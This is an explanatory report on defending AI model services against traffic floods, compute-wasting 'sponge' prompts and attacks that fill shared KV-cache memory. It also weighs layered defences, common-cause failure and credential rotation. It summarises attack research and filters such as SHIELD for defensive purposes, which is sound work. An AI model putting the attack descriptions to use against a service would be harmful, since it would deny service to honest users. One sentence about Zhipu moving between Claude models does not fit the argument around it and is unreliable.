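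Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* puts the largest recorded flood at 31.4 terabits a second. It lasted 35 seconds, according to IT Masters Mag's *Ataques DDoS de +1 Tbps se multiplicaron por seis*. It came from a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, which in the same period also reached peaks of 205 million requests and 9 billion packets a second. Cloudflare's reports on the first nine months of 2026 give no higher peak, but very large floods became more common. The company stopped 130 attacks above one terabit a second in the first quarter, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Cloudflare (2026) tentatively connects the third-quarter fall with police action against four large botnets. This explanation is uncertain because Cloudflare dates the action to early 2026, and the number of attacks peaked in the second quarter.

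These attack figures come from companies that sell protection, and each company measures only the traffic that crosses its own network. Arelion (2026), which operates an internet backbone, reports a peak of 6.1 terabits a second. For the first half of 2026, Cloudflare counted 23.2 million network-layer attacks, while Netscout counted 9.1 million DDoS attacks of all kinds. Trends within one company's figures are therefore more informative than comparisons between companies.

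Most floods end before an engineer can respond. In the third quarter, 96 per cent of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare stopped ended in under ten minutes, so protection has to be already running and act automatically. The damage can last longer than the flood because routes become unstable and software keeps retrying.

For a service under sustained attack, the rare long floods matter more than the typical ones. In the third quarter, the longest flood from Mirai-family botnets, which hijack devices such as cameras and home routers, lasted 49.7 hours. IT Masters Mag reports that the share of attacks lasting over three hours rose from 0.387 per cent in the first quarter to 0.828 per cent in the second, while the number of network-layer attacks rose from 10.04 million to 13.17 million. If the shares refer to network-layer attacks, the number of long ones grew from about 39,000 to about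 109,000.

### Spreading and removing the traffic

Anycast divides a flood geographically. Many sites announce the same network address, and internet routing sends each packet to one that is close in network terms. A botnet with devices all over the world therefore has its traffic split among many sites. Cloudflare has sites in more than 330 cities and reports a total capacity of 500 terabits a second. Divided evenly among those cities, the record flood would have put about 95 gigabits a second on each.

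Real botnets are less evenly distributed. In the second quarter of 2026, 21.4 per cent of the hostile web requests that Cloudflare stopped came from Brazil. With the same distribution, the record flood would have sent 6.7 terabits a second to the sites serving Brazil. Total capacity can therefore overstate the strength of the defence, because an attacker may be able to overload one region while the rest of the network has room.

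Anycast only divides the traffic, so scrubbing equipment must still remove the hostile part before it reaches the AI company's few data centres. This equipment drops malformed packets, unsolicited replies, and packets that match known attack patterns. It can also require new visitors to complete a short exchange, which a sender using a forged address could not do. The remaining traffic continues to the service. CyberInsider's *Aisuru botnet shatters DDoS record with new 29.7 Tbps attack* describes Cloudflare using anycast and automatic filtering to stop a flood from 113 countries within 69 seconds, although the attacker had randomised features of the packets to get past filters. The AI company should also configure its machines to accept traffic only from the scrubbing service, because an attacker who learns their addresses could otherwise bypass it.

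Carpet bombing makes scrubbing harder by spreading the flood over many addresses in one network. Suppose a company has 256 addresses and its filter reacts when any of them receives more than one gigabit a second. An attacker who sends half a gigabit a second to each address never triggers the filter, but delivers 128 gigabits a second to the links the addresses share. Netscout found that these attacks rose from 3.97 to 4.54 per cent of the total in a year. The operator can also measure traffic to the whole network, but blocking the whole network cuts off customers. An AI company cannot assume that its internet provider will filter the traffic for it. Providers acted on only 23 per cent of the attacks Netscout observed, because they often protect their shared equipment first and sell protection for individual customers separately.

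Attackers also change method from one quarter to the next. Floods that used CLDAP, a directory protocol that some organisations leave exposed to the internet, grew by 580 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, then fell to 0.05 per cent of attacks in the third. Reflection through DNS servers rose by 215 per cent in the third quarter, according to Cloudflare. Nobody has shown why, but attackers may have been responding to better filtering, or a few sellers of attacks may have changed what they offered. A filter tuned to one quarter's methods would have missed many of the next quarter's attacks. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks hit record scale as 1 Tbps+ campaigns become more common* (2026) reports that attackers also combine methods in a single attack.

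### Limits on each account

Scrubbing can't remove a request that looks exactly like a customer's. Operators therefore also limit how much each account may send, often with a method called a token bucket. To avoid confusion with the tokens of text that a model produces, the tokens in the bucket are "permits" here. Each account has a bucket that holds at most *b* permits and refills at a rate of *r* permits a minute. Every request uses one permit, and when the bucket is empty the gateway refuses the request or makes it wait. In any period of *T* minutes, the account can therefore send at most

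*b* + *rT*

requests. With 10 permits a minute and room for 20, an account that has been quiet can send 30 requests in its first minute and 620 in its first hour. The stored permits allow for honest software that works in bursts, while the refill rate limits the long-term load.

This limit is weak because it applies to each account separately. Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the distillation campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. At 10 requests a minute each, that many accounts could send 240,000 requests a minute without exceeding the limit. Full buckets of 20 would let them send another 480,000 at the start. To hold their combined traffic to 10,000 requests a minute, the operator would have to restrict every account to one request every 2.4 minutes, which would make a chatbot almost unusable.

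A limit on total traffic protects the machines but not the customers. Suppose honest users send 60,000 requests a minute, attackers send 240,000, and the service can answer 100,000. If the gateway chooses at random, it serves a third of each group and turns away 40,000 honest requests, many of which are then retried. Limiting each group of accounts that share a payment method or an owner would work better, but this requires telling attackers from customers.

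The 4,000 requests a second in this example could exhaust an AI service because of the work each request causes. A filter that measures volume would not flag them as a flood, since the rate is about one fifty-thousandth of the 205 million requests a second that the record botnet reached.

### What AI providers have confirmed

The clearest case dates from 8 November 2023, when OpenAI began investigating outages of ChatGPT and its developer interface at 12:03 p.m. Pacific time. It applied a fix within an hour, but the outages were continuing at 5:23 p.m., according to CRN's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Outages Likely Caused By DDoS Attacks*. OpenAI did not report a traffic pattern "reflective of a DDoS attack" until 7:49 p.m. The attacker may have changed method after the first fix, or the fix may have addressed the wrong problem, but OpenAI did not explain which.

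One developer received an error for sending too many requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals ChatGPT Is Being DDoS-ed*. If the developer had stayed within the limit, the service was refusing legitimate customers as part of its response to the attack. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, but CPO Magazine notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence of the group's involvement and that criminals sometimes claim attacks they did not carry out.

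In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations and blamed large-scale attacks. Its chatbot was also gaining users extremely quickly, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of the strain came from attackers.

More recent evidence is less direct. Cloudflare reported that DDoS traffic against AI companies rose by as much as 347 per cent in September 2025, but the danger is hard to judge without the starting level. None of the companies involved in the outages of 3 September 2026 has attributed them to an attack. Popularity can also strain a service. When Claude's website and apps failed in early March 2026, Anthropic spoke of "unprecedented demand" over the previous week (Carrier Management, 2026). Businesses that had built Claude's models into their own systems kept their access. There is good evidence that floods of traffic reach AI companies, but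 little public evidence of how well their defences work, since companies have no obligation to announce attacks they stopped.

### Why one request costs more than another

A model first reads the whole prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, in the prompt and in the answer so far. To avoid recalculating everything at each step, the software stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called a key and a value, in every layer of the model. These lists make up the KV cache. For a standard model, a request with *L* tokens needs

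2 × *L* × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

bytes of memory. The 2 counts the key and the value, and the heads are parallel parts of a layer that each store their own lists.

A model roughly the shape of the open model Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, needs 147,456 bytes of memory for each token. If the operator makes 90 per cent of a 48-gigabyte accelerator's memory available, the model's weights take 16 gigabytes and about 27 remain. Ignoring some working memory, this is enough for about 180,000 tokens, or 180 requests of 1,000 tokens each but only six of 30,000.

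The number of requests in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by the time each takes. If the 24,000 accounts send 4,000 requests a second and each takes ten seconds, 40,000 are in progress. At 1,000 tokens each, they would fill about 220 of these accelerators. At 30,000 tokens each, they would fill more than 6,000, even if they took no longer to answer. A limit on the number of requests does not distinguish between these two loads.

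### What happens when the memory fills

Long answers were a more obvious danger when serving software collected requests into a batch and waited for the longest answer before starting the next batch. Modern software uses continuous batching, which updates the batch after every token, so a waiting request can replace a finished one immediately. Suppose a machine has places for 16 requests, and one answer needs 5,000 tokens while all the others need 200. The older method would complete 15 short answers in the time the long one takes. Continuous batching can complete 375, because each of the other 15 places serves 25 requests in turn.

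Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested how well this protects other customers. They ran Qwen3-8B on one accelerator with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Between half and three quarters of the requests were hostile, using an existing attack that makes a model write very long answers. Honest users waited only 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for the first token. Later tokens came about 7 per cent more slowly, because the accelerator has to read the stored keys and values of all current requests at every step.

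This protection depends on spare memory. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so if the first request in line needs more memory than is free, even requests small enough to fit must wait behind it. This is called head-of-line blocking. Requests already running also need more memory with each token. When memory runs out, the scheduler has to remove one of them and later recompute the lost part of its cache or copy it back from slower memory. When memory is nearly full, the machine can spend much of its time repeating work.

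Wang and colleagues built an attack that keeps the shared memory close to this limit. The table shows how many seconds honest users waited, on average, for their first token. LoopLLM and ExtendAttack are older attacks designed only to make the model produce long answers.

| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Pressure on shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
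| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

Before rounding, the new attack multiplied the wait by 75 for Qwen and by 742 for Gemma. The paper's summary gives these two figures but leaves out the 68-fold increase for the third model. The table also shows an exception to the claim that long answers do little harm to other users. On the third model, ExtendAttack alone caused a longer wait than this version of the new attack. Long answers seem harmless only if they don't fill the memory, and in these tests they sometimes did.

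The results may not carry over to a large provider. The table comes from a single accelerator running a small model with vLLM's default settings. All customers shared one pool of memory, with no quotas or prompt filtering. A provider with thousands of accelerators spreads requests over many groups, so an attacker would have to fill many memory pools at once. When Wang and colleagues divided the model among more accelerators in the same server, the extra memory helped, and with eight accelerators an attack of the same strength no longer worked. They did not attack any commercial service or test models divided among several servers.

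In a simulation using recorded traffic patterns, the attack cost about 40 per cent less at busy times, because legitimate requests had already filled part of the memory. Spare capacity that is enough at night may therefore be too little in the afternoon. Adding accelerators also raises the defender's costs permanently, while the attacker pays only during the attack.

### Sharing the memory

The simplest protection is to cap the length of the answer. In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens for the prompt and answer together, was almost unaffected. Its average time to first token was 127 milliseconds under the new attack and 144 without any attack. The cap may not be the only reason, because this model also tends to finish its answers early. A cap is a problem for customers who need long answers, for example to rewrite a large program. Wang and colleagues doubt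 that hard caps can last, since AI companies compete to handle longer texts. An operator can reduce the problem by setting a low cap by default and raising it for established customers.

A memory quota limits how much of the KV cache one customer can hold at a time. With a quota of 5 per cent, twenty accounts acting together can still fill the memory, so the quota has to apply to the person or organisation behind the accounts, as far as the operator can identify them. A quota also wastes capacity. On the accelerator in the example, 5 per cent is about 9,000 tokens, so a customer with a 30,000-token document could not process it even if the machine were empty. The operator could let customers exceed their quota while memory is free and remove their requests when others need it, but would then have to redo the work on those requests.

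Fair queueing shares out work rather than memory. The scheduler keeps a running total of the work it has done for each customer, measured in tokens, and gives the next free place to the waiting customer with the lowest total. If 100 honest customers and an attacker with one account all have requests waiting, the attacker gets about 1 per cent of the work, however many requests it sends. With 900 accounts, it would get 90 per cent. An honest customer who submits long documents quickly builds up a high total and may then wait a long time. Fair queueing also doesn't remove running requests from memory, so other customers' answers can stay slow after the queue has become fair.

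The scheduler can also let small requests pass a large one that doesn't fit. If 2,000 tokens of memory are free and the first request in line needs 8,000, ten requests of 200 tokens each could start immediately. This removes most head-of-line blocking and doesn't require identifying the attacker. But small requests may keep taking the free memory so that the large one never starts, and an attacker who knows the rule could cause this by sending small requests. The operator can limit how long a request may be overtaken, but once that time runs out, the requests behind it have to wait again.

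When memory ran out, the tested system's scheduler removed the request that had arrived last, which often comes from an honest user. Wang and colleagues also suggest changing this rule to remove the request that holds the most memory. Long requests would then be the most likely to be removed, whether they came from an attacker or from an honest customer with a long document, and the accelerator would have to recompute more each time. They did not test this change and give no measurements for quotas, fair queueing or overtaking, so their case for these measures rests on how the scheduler works.

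Pricing can make attackers pay for the resources they use, but a price per token does this imperfectly. Leaving the prompt aside, an answer of *n* tokens holds one token in memory after the first step, two after the second, and *n* after the last, which adds up to about *n*²/2 over all the steps. An answer ten times as long therefore costs ten times as much but uses about a hundred times as much memory over time. A price per token that rises with length would correct this, but customers would find their bills harder to predict. Pricing is also a weak deterrent against sabotage. At the prices Wang and colleagues assumed, a run of their attack cost less than a dollar in the main tests and about three to four dollars in some others, and an attacker with a stolen key passes the bill to someone else.

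When these measures aren't enough, the operator can shed load by refusing or postponing less important work so that the rest can continue. The operator can usually start with work that nobody is waiting for, such as overnight document processing. Choosing among the remaining requests is harder. In the earlier example, the service could answer 100,000 requests a minute and received 60,000 honest and 240,000 hostile ones. Suppose that 50,000 of the honest requests come from accounts older than the attack, and that the operator serves old accounts first. All 50,000 are answered, and the remaining capacity covers a fifth of the requests from new accounts, including 2,000 honest ones. Honest users then receive 52,000 answers a minute, compared with 20,000 if the operator chose requests at random.

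New customers bear most of this burden, as they did when DeepSeek limited registrations. The rule also fails against attackers who steal keys from old accounts or open their own accounts months in advance. Load shedding works best at the gateway, before an accelerator has processed the prompt. The refusal should include how long the customer's software should wait before retrying, because immediate retries would bring back much of the load.

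### Recognising expensive prompts

Another approach is to block sponge attacks, which are prompts designed to use excessive computation, before they reach the model. Older filters measure perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to a language model. They catch meaningless strings but miss fluent instructions that produce very long answers.

*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter with three stages, each of which can reject a request. It first compares the meaning of the prompt with a store of known attacks. It then searches the prompt for fragments of those attacks, which an attacker may have hidden in a long harmless text. Finally, a language model, separate from the one that answers customers, judges whether the prompt is designed to waste computation. If an attack gets through and produces an abnormally long answer, the system tests parts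 of the prompt on an isolated copy of the model, finds the part responsible and adds it to the store. If the attack is a new kind, the system also rewrites the instructions for the final stage.

Sivaroopan and colleagues compared SHIELD with a perplexity filter and with a simpler filter that also uses a language model. The scores combine precision and recall, and 100 is perfect.

| Attack set | Kind of prompt | Perplexity filter | Simpler model-based filter | SHIELD |
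|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | Fluent text | 36.51 | 87.57 | 100.00 |
| EOGen | Mixed | 95.77 | 81.34 | 95.32 |
| GCG-DoS | Meaningless strings | 96.07 | 96.86 | 99.85 |
| RL-GOAL | Meaningless strings | 99.19 | 93.71 | 99.60 |

SHIELD's large improvement over the perplexity filter is on fluent text. The filter was already good on meaningless strings and was slightly better than SHIELD on the mixed prompts. SHIELD also had the advantage of starting with 15 examples of each kind of attack in its store, so its scores mostly measure how well it recognises further examples of a known kind.

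The filter adds a long delay. Its three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. Sivaroopan and colleagues expect the average to fall as the store grows, because the faster stages will catch more of the attacks. But nearly all requests are legitimate, and a legitimate request has to pass all three stages, which takes about 1.8 seconds. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a legitimate user of an unattacked server waited 0.15 seconds or less for the first token. An operator could reserve the slow stage for suspicious accounts, or let the model begin its answer while the check runs, which would waste some computation on requests that are then blocked.

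The final stage needs its own accelerators and could become a target. Sivaroopan and colleagues therefore limit the length of its output, and suggest treating a request as suspicious if the check reaches that limit. They set the similarity threshold so that it produced no false alarms on a validation set of 100 prompts. Even if all 100 were legitimate, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3 per cent, which would mean refusing many customers at a large service.

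The SHIELD paper reports no test against an attacker who knew how SHIELD works and revised prompts to get past it, and it describes defence against such attackers as an open problem. Experiments by Le and colleagues give reason for caution, since a filter that worked well against prewritten jailbreaks was almost useless once a program kept revising them. Like their self-updating filter, SHIELD learns from an attack only after it has succeeded. The attack on shared memory may be even harder for SHIELD to recognise, because its prompts read as ordinary text. The harm comes from the number and timing of the requests, which a filter that judges one prompt at a time does not consider.

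## How much protection does each further layer add?

No filter, limit or quota described so far stops every attack, so operators put several in a row, each called a layer. For example, a prompt that needs a lot of computation and comes from a fraudulent account might have to pass an identity check, a rate limit, a content filter and a memory quota.

Several layers that each miss many attacks can together stop almost all of them, provided their misses are independent. If each of four layers misses 10 per cent of attacks, the share that passes all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. A fifth layer of the same quality would reduce this to 1 in 100,000. Independence means that the second layer misses 10 per cent of the attacks that got past the first, the same share as it misses of all attacks. If whatever fools the first layer also tends to fool the second, more attacks get through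 than the multiplication predicts.

### When layers fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when several layers fail at once for the same reason. Nuclear engineers developed much of the theory, because a reactor's backup equipment helps little if one fault disables all of it. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 US reactor safety study.

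The simplest model uses a number called the beta factor, written β. It divides each layer's misses into a share β with a common cause, which defeats every layer, and a remainder that is independent. If each of *n* layers misses a share *q* of attacks, the share that passes all of them is approximately

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ.

The table uses *q* = 0.1 and compares full independence with β = 0.1, where a tenth of each layer's misses have the same cause.

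| Layers | Attacks that pass, all misses independent | Attacks that pass, a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

The term β*q* is 0.01 here and does not depend on the number of layers, so about 1 in 100 attacks will pass however many layers the operator adds. The fifth layer stops only 0.6 per cent of the attacks that passed the other four. If it also wrongly refuses 1 per cent of honest requests, it blocks a larger share of those than of the remaining attacks. Halving β would halve the number of successful attacks, which adding more layers could not do.

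As PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains, the model assumes that the common cause defeats the whole group, which is pessimistic. If the cause defeated only two of the four layers, and the other two failed independently, about 1 in 5,500 attacks would pass. The value of β is also uncertain. Nuclear engineers can estimate such numbers from records of equipment failures, but there is no public collection of labelled attacks on AI services, so the value of 0.1 used here is only an illustration.

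Attackers also try more than once. If each independent attempt passes with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and about an 87 per cent chance in 200. At 1 in 10,000, the chance in 200 attempts is only 2 per cent, but it rises to 86 per cent in 20,000. A network of 24,000 fraudulent accounts could make that many attempts without using any account twice. These figures assume that the attacker keeps changing the method, because repeating an identical request against a fixed rule usually gives the same result.

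### Do separately built defences fail separately?

An operator might hope that layers built by different people will fail independently. Software engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. With three programs, at least two must fail on the same input for the system to fail.

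Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and counted a failure if any of 241 outputs differed from those of a program they trusted.

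Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The shared faults involved programs from both universities. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, so rounding errors gave wrong answers in borderline cases.

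Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available, and that the critics had not tested independence statistically. They also cited Eckhardt and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs that included one of the critics and reached the same conclusion. The reply is convincing about independence, since that study used a method close to the critics' own and still found shared failures.

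Redundancy still helps. In the 1986 experiment, single programs failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and groups of three with a majority vote failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one. Voting therefore reduced failures roughly seventeenfold, instead of the several hundredfold expected with independent failures.

AI tools now write much of the software that companies use, and their programs show the same pattern. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents with models from several companies, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, even when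 they came from different agents and used different programming languages. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the highest number from 10,469 to 419. Voting therefore removed most of the failures peculiar to one program but left those that several programs shared.

Using different AI models helps only partly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all five. An operator who runs two content filters in a row, both built on the same language model, should likewise expect much less protection than the product of their miss rates implies. These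 experiments concern programming errors, so they don't give a value of β for security layers.

Testing cannot easily establish that value either. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 in 10,000 attacks gets through, an operator would have to see about 30,000 representative attacks all fail. Butler and Finelli make a similar argument about software that lives depend on in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high.

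### Why an attacker is worse than bad luck

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about one random input in 800 made two or more programs fail. Such failures stay rare if inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds one of these inputs can send it every time. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, makes the same distinction for nuclear sites. A safety system must handle random hazards and human error, while a security system faces people who may think of a strategy its designers did not.

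Attackers can also learn to get past the layers one at a time. Suppose each try has a one in ten chance of getting past any given layer. If the service reveals only whether the whole attack worked, the attacker needs about 10,000 tries on average to pass four layers. If it reveals which layer blocked the attempt, the attacker can get past the first in about ten tries, keep what worked, and spend about ten more on each of the others, for a total of about 40. Real attacks are usually harder than this, since a change that gets past one layer may make the attack stop working against another. But an error message that identifies the layer can remove most of the benefit of having several.

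Attackers can also go around the layers. If the main entrance has four independent layers and an older interface for business partners has two, 1 in 100 attacks on the older interface will get through. Once attackers find that interface, the strength of the main entrance hardly matters. Zhipu did this when it moved from Claude Fable to Claude Opus 4.6.

Some routes of attack bypass the gateway. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller, a small processor in each server that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely, even if its main software has failed. The controller has its own network connection and extensive rights over the server, so an intruder who took control of it could switch the machine off without sending any requests through the filters and rate limits.

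### Can another layer make the defence worse?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this advice. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gave three reasons why more guards might produce less security:

- Common-mode error: an added guard may help the attackers. If one guard in 100 would do so, a force of five has a 5 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a force of 20 has an 18 per cent chance.
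- Social shirking: each guard may do less because others are there.
- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected may take greater risks.

Bunn agreed that these effects exist but replied that there was no public data on how strong they are. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each further guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard leaves the others with 85 or 95 per cent of their previous effectiveness. The table gives the percentage chance that at least one guard stops the attack.

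| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Keep 85 per cent | Keep 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 84 | 87 | 92 |
| 4 | 76 | 92 | 98 |
| 6 | 0 | 91 | over 99 |
| 10 | 0 | 85 | over 99 |

Adding a sixth guard to five is disastrous, slightly harmful or slightly useful, depending on the assumption. Bunn also described ways a larger force can be better than the sum of its members. Guards may run away if they expect to be outgunned, but stand and fight if their force is stronger. A large force also has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. A single traitor could decide a fight between five guards and three attackers, but probably not if there were 20 guards.

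Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. Because the simulation was built on those hypotheses, it shows that they can make added security backfire, but not how often this happens. Bunn proposed measuring this effect in exercises with mock attackers.

For an AI service, common-mode error is the most relevant of Sagan's reasons. A security program that runs with administrator rights on every server resembles an extra guard with keys to every room. If an attacker takes over the program, or its maker sends out a faulty update, it can disable the machines it was meant to protect. Shirking is also possible, for instance if the team responsible for one filter tolerates misses because another filter follows it. Layers can also lapse or cause outages of their own, which are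 problems of upkeep.

### Drawing a dependency table

An operator can find many common causes of failure by writing down what each layer depends on. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups components that are likely to fail together because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. In an AI service, the layers most often share an identity provider (the system staff use to sign in), administrators, a cloud account, a software library or a vendor. The table shows a made-up service.

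| Layer | Identity provider | Administrators | Cloud account | Software library | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic scrubbing | A | Network team | Vendor's own | Vendor's own | X |
| Customer identity check | A | Platform team | Main | Gateway library | None |
| Rate limits | A | Platform team | Main | Gateway library | None |
| Content filter | A | Platform team | Main | Gateway library | Y |
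| Alarms and logs | A | Platform team | Main | Logging library | X |

The operator draws such a table by listing the layers, including the alarms, and recording what each one needs to run and who can change it or switch it off. The operator then checks each column for repeated entries. Identity provider A appears in all five rows, so an attacker who controls it could sign in as any administrator and turn off every layer. If A only stops working, the layers may keep running, but staff won't be able to repair them. Vendor X supplies both the scrubbing and the alarms, so one failure there could let in a flood without setting off an alarm.

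The operator can then cross out one entry at a time and count the remaining layers. Without provider A, none are left. If staff used a separate sign-in for scrubbing and alarms, two would remain. The entries have their own dependencies, so the operator should also check what A runs on. If A runs in the main cloud account, the two columns describe a single point of failure.

Real services have dependencies like these. Guo and Tomlinson place identity management, monitoring and DNS together in the management zone, and the gateway both limits and filters requests. On 2 June 2026, one faulty configuration at OpenAI disrupted both Codex's rate limits and ChatGPT logins. In March 2026, the same credential-stealing program was inside both LiteLLM, a gateway, and Trivy, a security scanner, so a company that used Trivy to check LiteLLM could have had both compromised.

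The table is also useful after an attack. When one component in a nuclear plant proves deficient, the NRC raises its estimate of the chance that the redundant components will fail too. Similarly, an operator who finds a flaw in the rate limits should immediately examine everything else that uses the gateway library.

However, a dependency table lists only known dependencies. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately, and their shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. A table would have shown that they used the same specification and programming language, but not that four of them would misunderstand cosines in the same way.

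### What makes layers differ

Separate credentials for each layer are the most direct remedy for the problem in the table. No single account should be able to change two layers, and the people who run a layer should not be able to delete its alarms. One stolen password can then do less damage, but emergency repairs are slower because engineers need more accounts and help from more colleagues.

Layers also need different mechanisms. Two filters that read the prompt may both accept the same attack wording, even if different companies sell them. A memory quota doesn't read the prompt, so wording that gets past a filter has no effect on the quota. An attacker could get around the quota by spreading requests over many accounts, but that requires a different kind of work and leaves different traces.

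Detection should give the attacker no answer. The service can return the same error whichever layer refused, and send the alarm only to the operator. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt leads the operator to expel the attacker with probability *d*. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding (*p*) and each failed attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the attacker expelled (*d*), the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 9 per cent. With 200 undisturbed attempts, it would be 87 per cent. A detector that catches only a tenth of failed attempts can therefore be worth more than another layer that shares the old weaknesses. This calculation assumes that an expelled attacker cannot return. An attacker with thousands of spare accounts can, so the operator has to find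 and remove the whole group of accounts.

People also need time to respond. Bunn observes that the best guards are useless if nobody detects the attackers, or if nothing delays them until the guards arrive. Only the delay after detection counts. If three layers each hold an intruder for an hour, staff have up to three hours to respond when the alarm sounds at the first layer, but at most one when it sounds only at the third. An operator can create delay by requiring a second person to approve large changes or by limiting how many machines one command can affect. These measures don't help against floods that end before anyone can respond.

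### Zero trust and hardware roots of trust

Guo and Tomlinson recommend two further kinds of layer. One is zero trust, in which even requests inside the data centre need authorisation. Its designers assume that some intruder will get in, and they try to stop the intruder from moving between machines. Without zero trust, someone who broke into a storage server might reach the scheduler simply because both are on the internal network.

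Guo and Tomlinson write that zero trust keeps an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised, but this depends on which component it is. An attacker who controls the identity provider can issue valid permissions for everything else. Zero trust also accepts a stolen key until it expires or somebody revokes it, and it doesn't stop employees from misusing the permissions they need for their work. A customer who distils the model or fills the KV cache with long prompts may be authorised, and a flood on the network links does its damage before any identity check.

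A hardware root of trust is a component that attackers cannot alter, such as a security chip, and it protects the lowest level of a machine. It checks the first software that runs when the machine starts, and each piece of software then checks the next in a chain of trust. This protects against malicious changes to firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. Without these checks, malicious firmware can survive even if staff replace the disks and reinstall all the other software.

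The start-up check confirms that the software is what its maker approved, but approved software can still contain a flaw, and an attacker who corrupts the maker's release process may get malicious code approved. It also misses attacks on programs that are already running. If every server uses the same chip, a flaw in the chip's design affects them all.

Some chips also offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated during processing, so even the data centre's operator cannot read it. This can protect a model's weights on rented machines, but it does little for availability, because whoever controls the machine can still turn it off.

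## When does rotating keys, addresses and servers help?

Defences that never change give an attacker time to study them. Someone who has found a server's address, stolen a key or worked out which wording passes a filter can keep using what they have until the operator changes the address, key or filter. Rotation means making these changes on a schedule or at random, so that what the attacker has learned or stolen stops working. Armies changed their cipher settings in wartime for the same reason.

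An operator can rotate many parts of an AI service, and each replacement takes something different from the attacker.

| What the operator replaces | What the attacker loses | What the attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials (passwords, API keys, login tokens) | Access with a stolen copy | Any method of stealing the new one |
| Certificates and their private keys | The ability to impersonate the service | Control of any server that holds the new key |
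| Network addresses | A known target for scans and direct floods | Everything reachable through the public name |
| Server images (the software a server starts from) | Malicious programs on the server | The flaw that let them in, if the new image has it too |
| Assignments of customers to servers | The chance to keep disrupting the same neighbours | The accounts |
| Filter rules | Wording that used to pass | Methods that no rule covers |

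Rotating only one of keys, addresses or servers often fails. An intruder who still controls a server can read a new key as soon as the operator installs it, so the operator has to rebuild the server before replacing its keys. Even then, the intruder may return through the flaw they first used.

### What daily replacement does to different attacks

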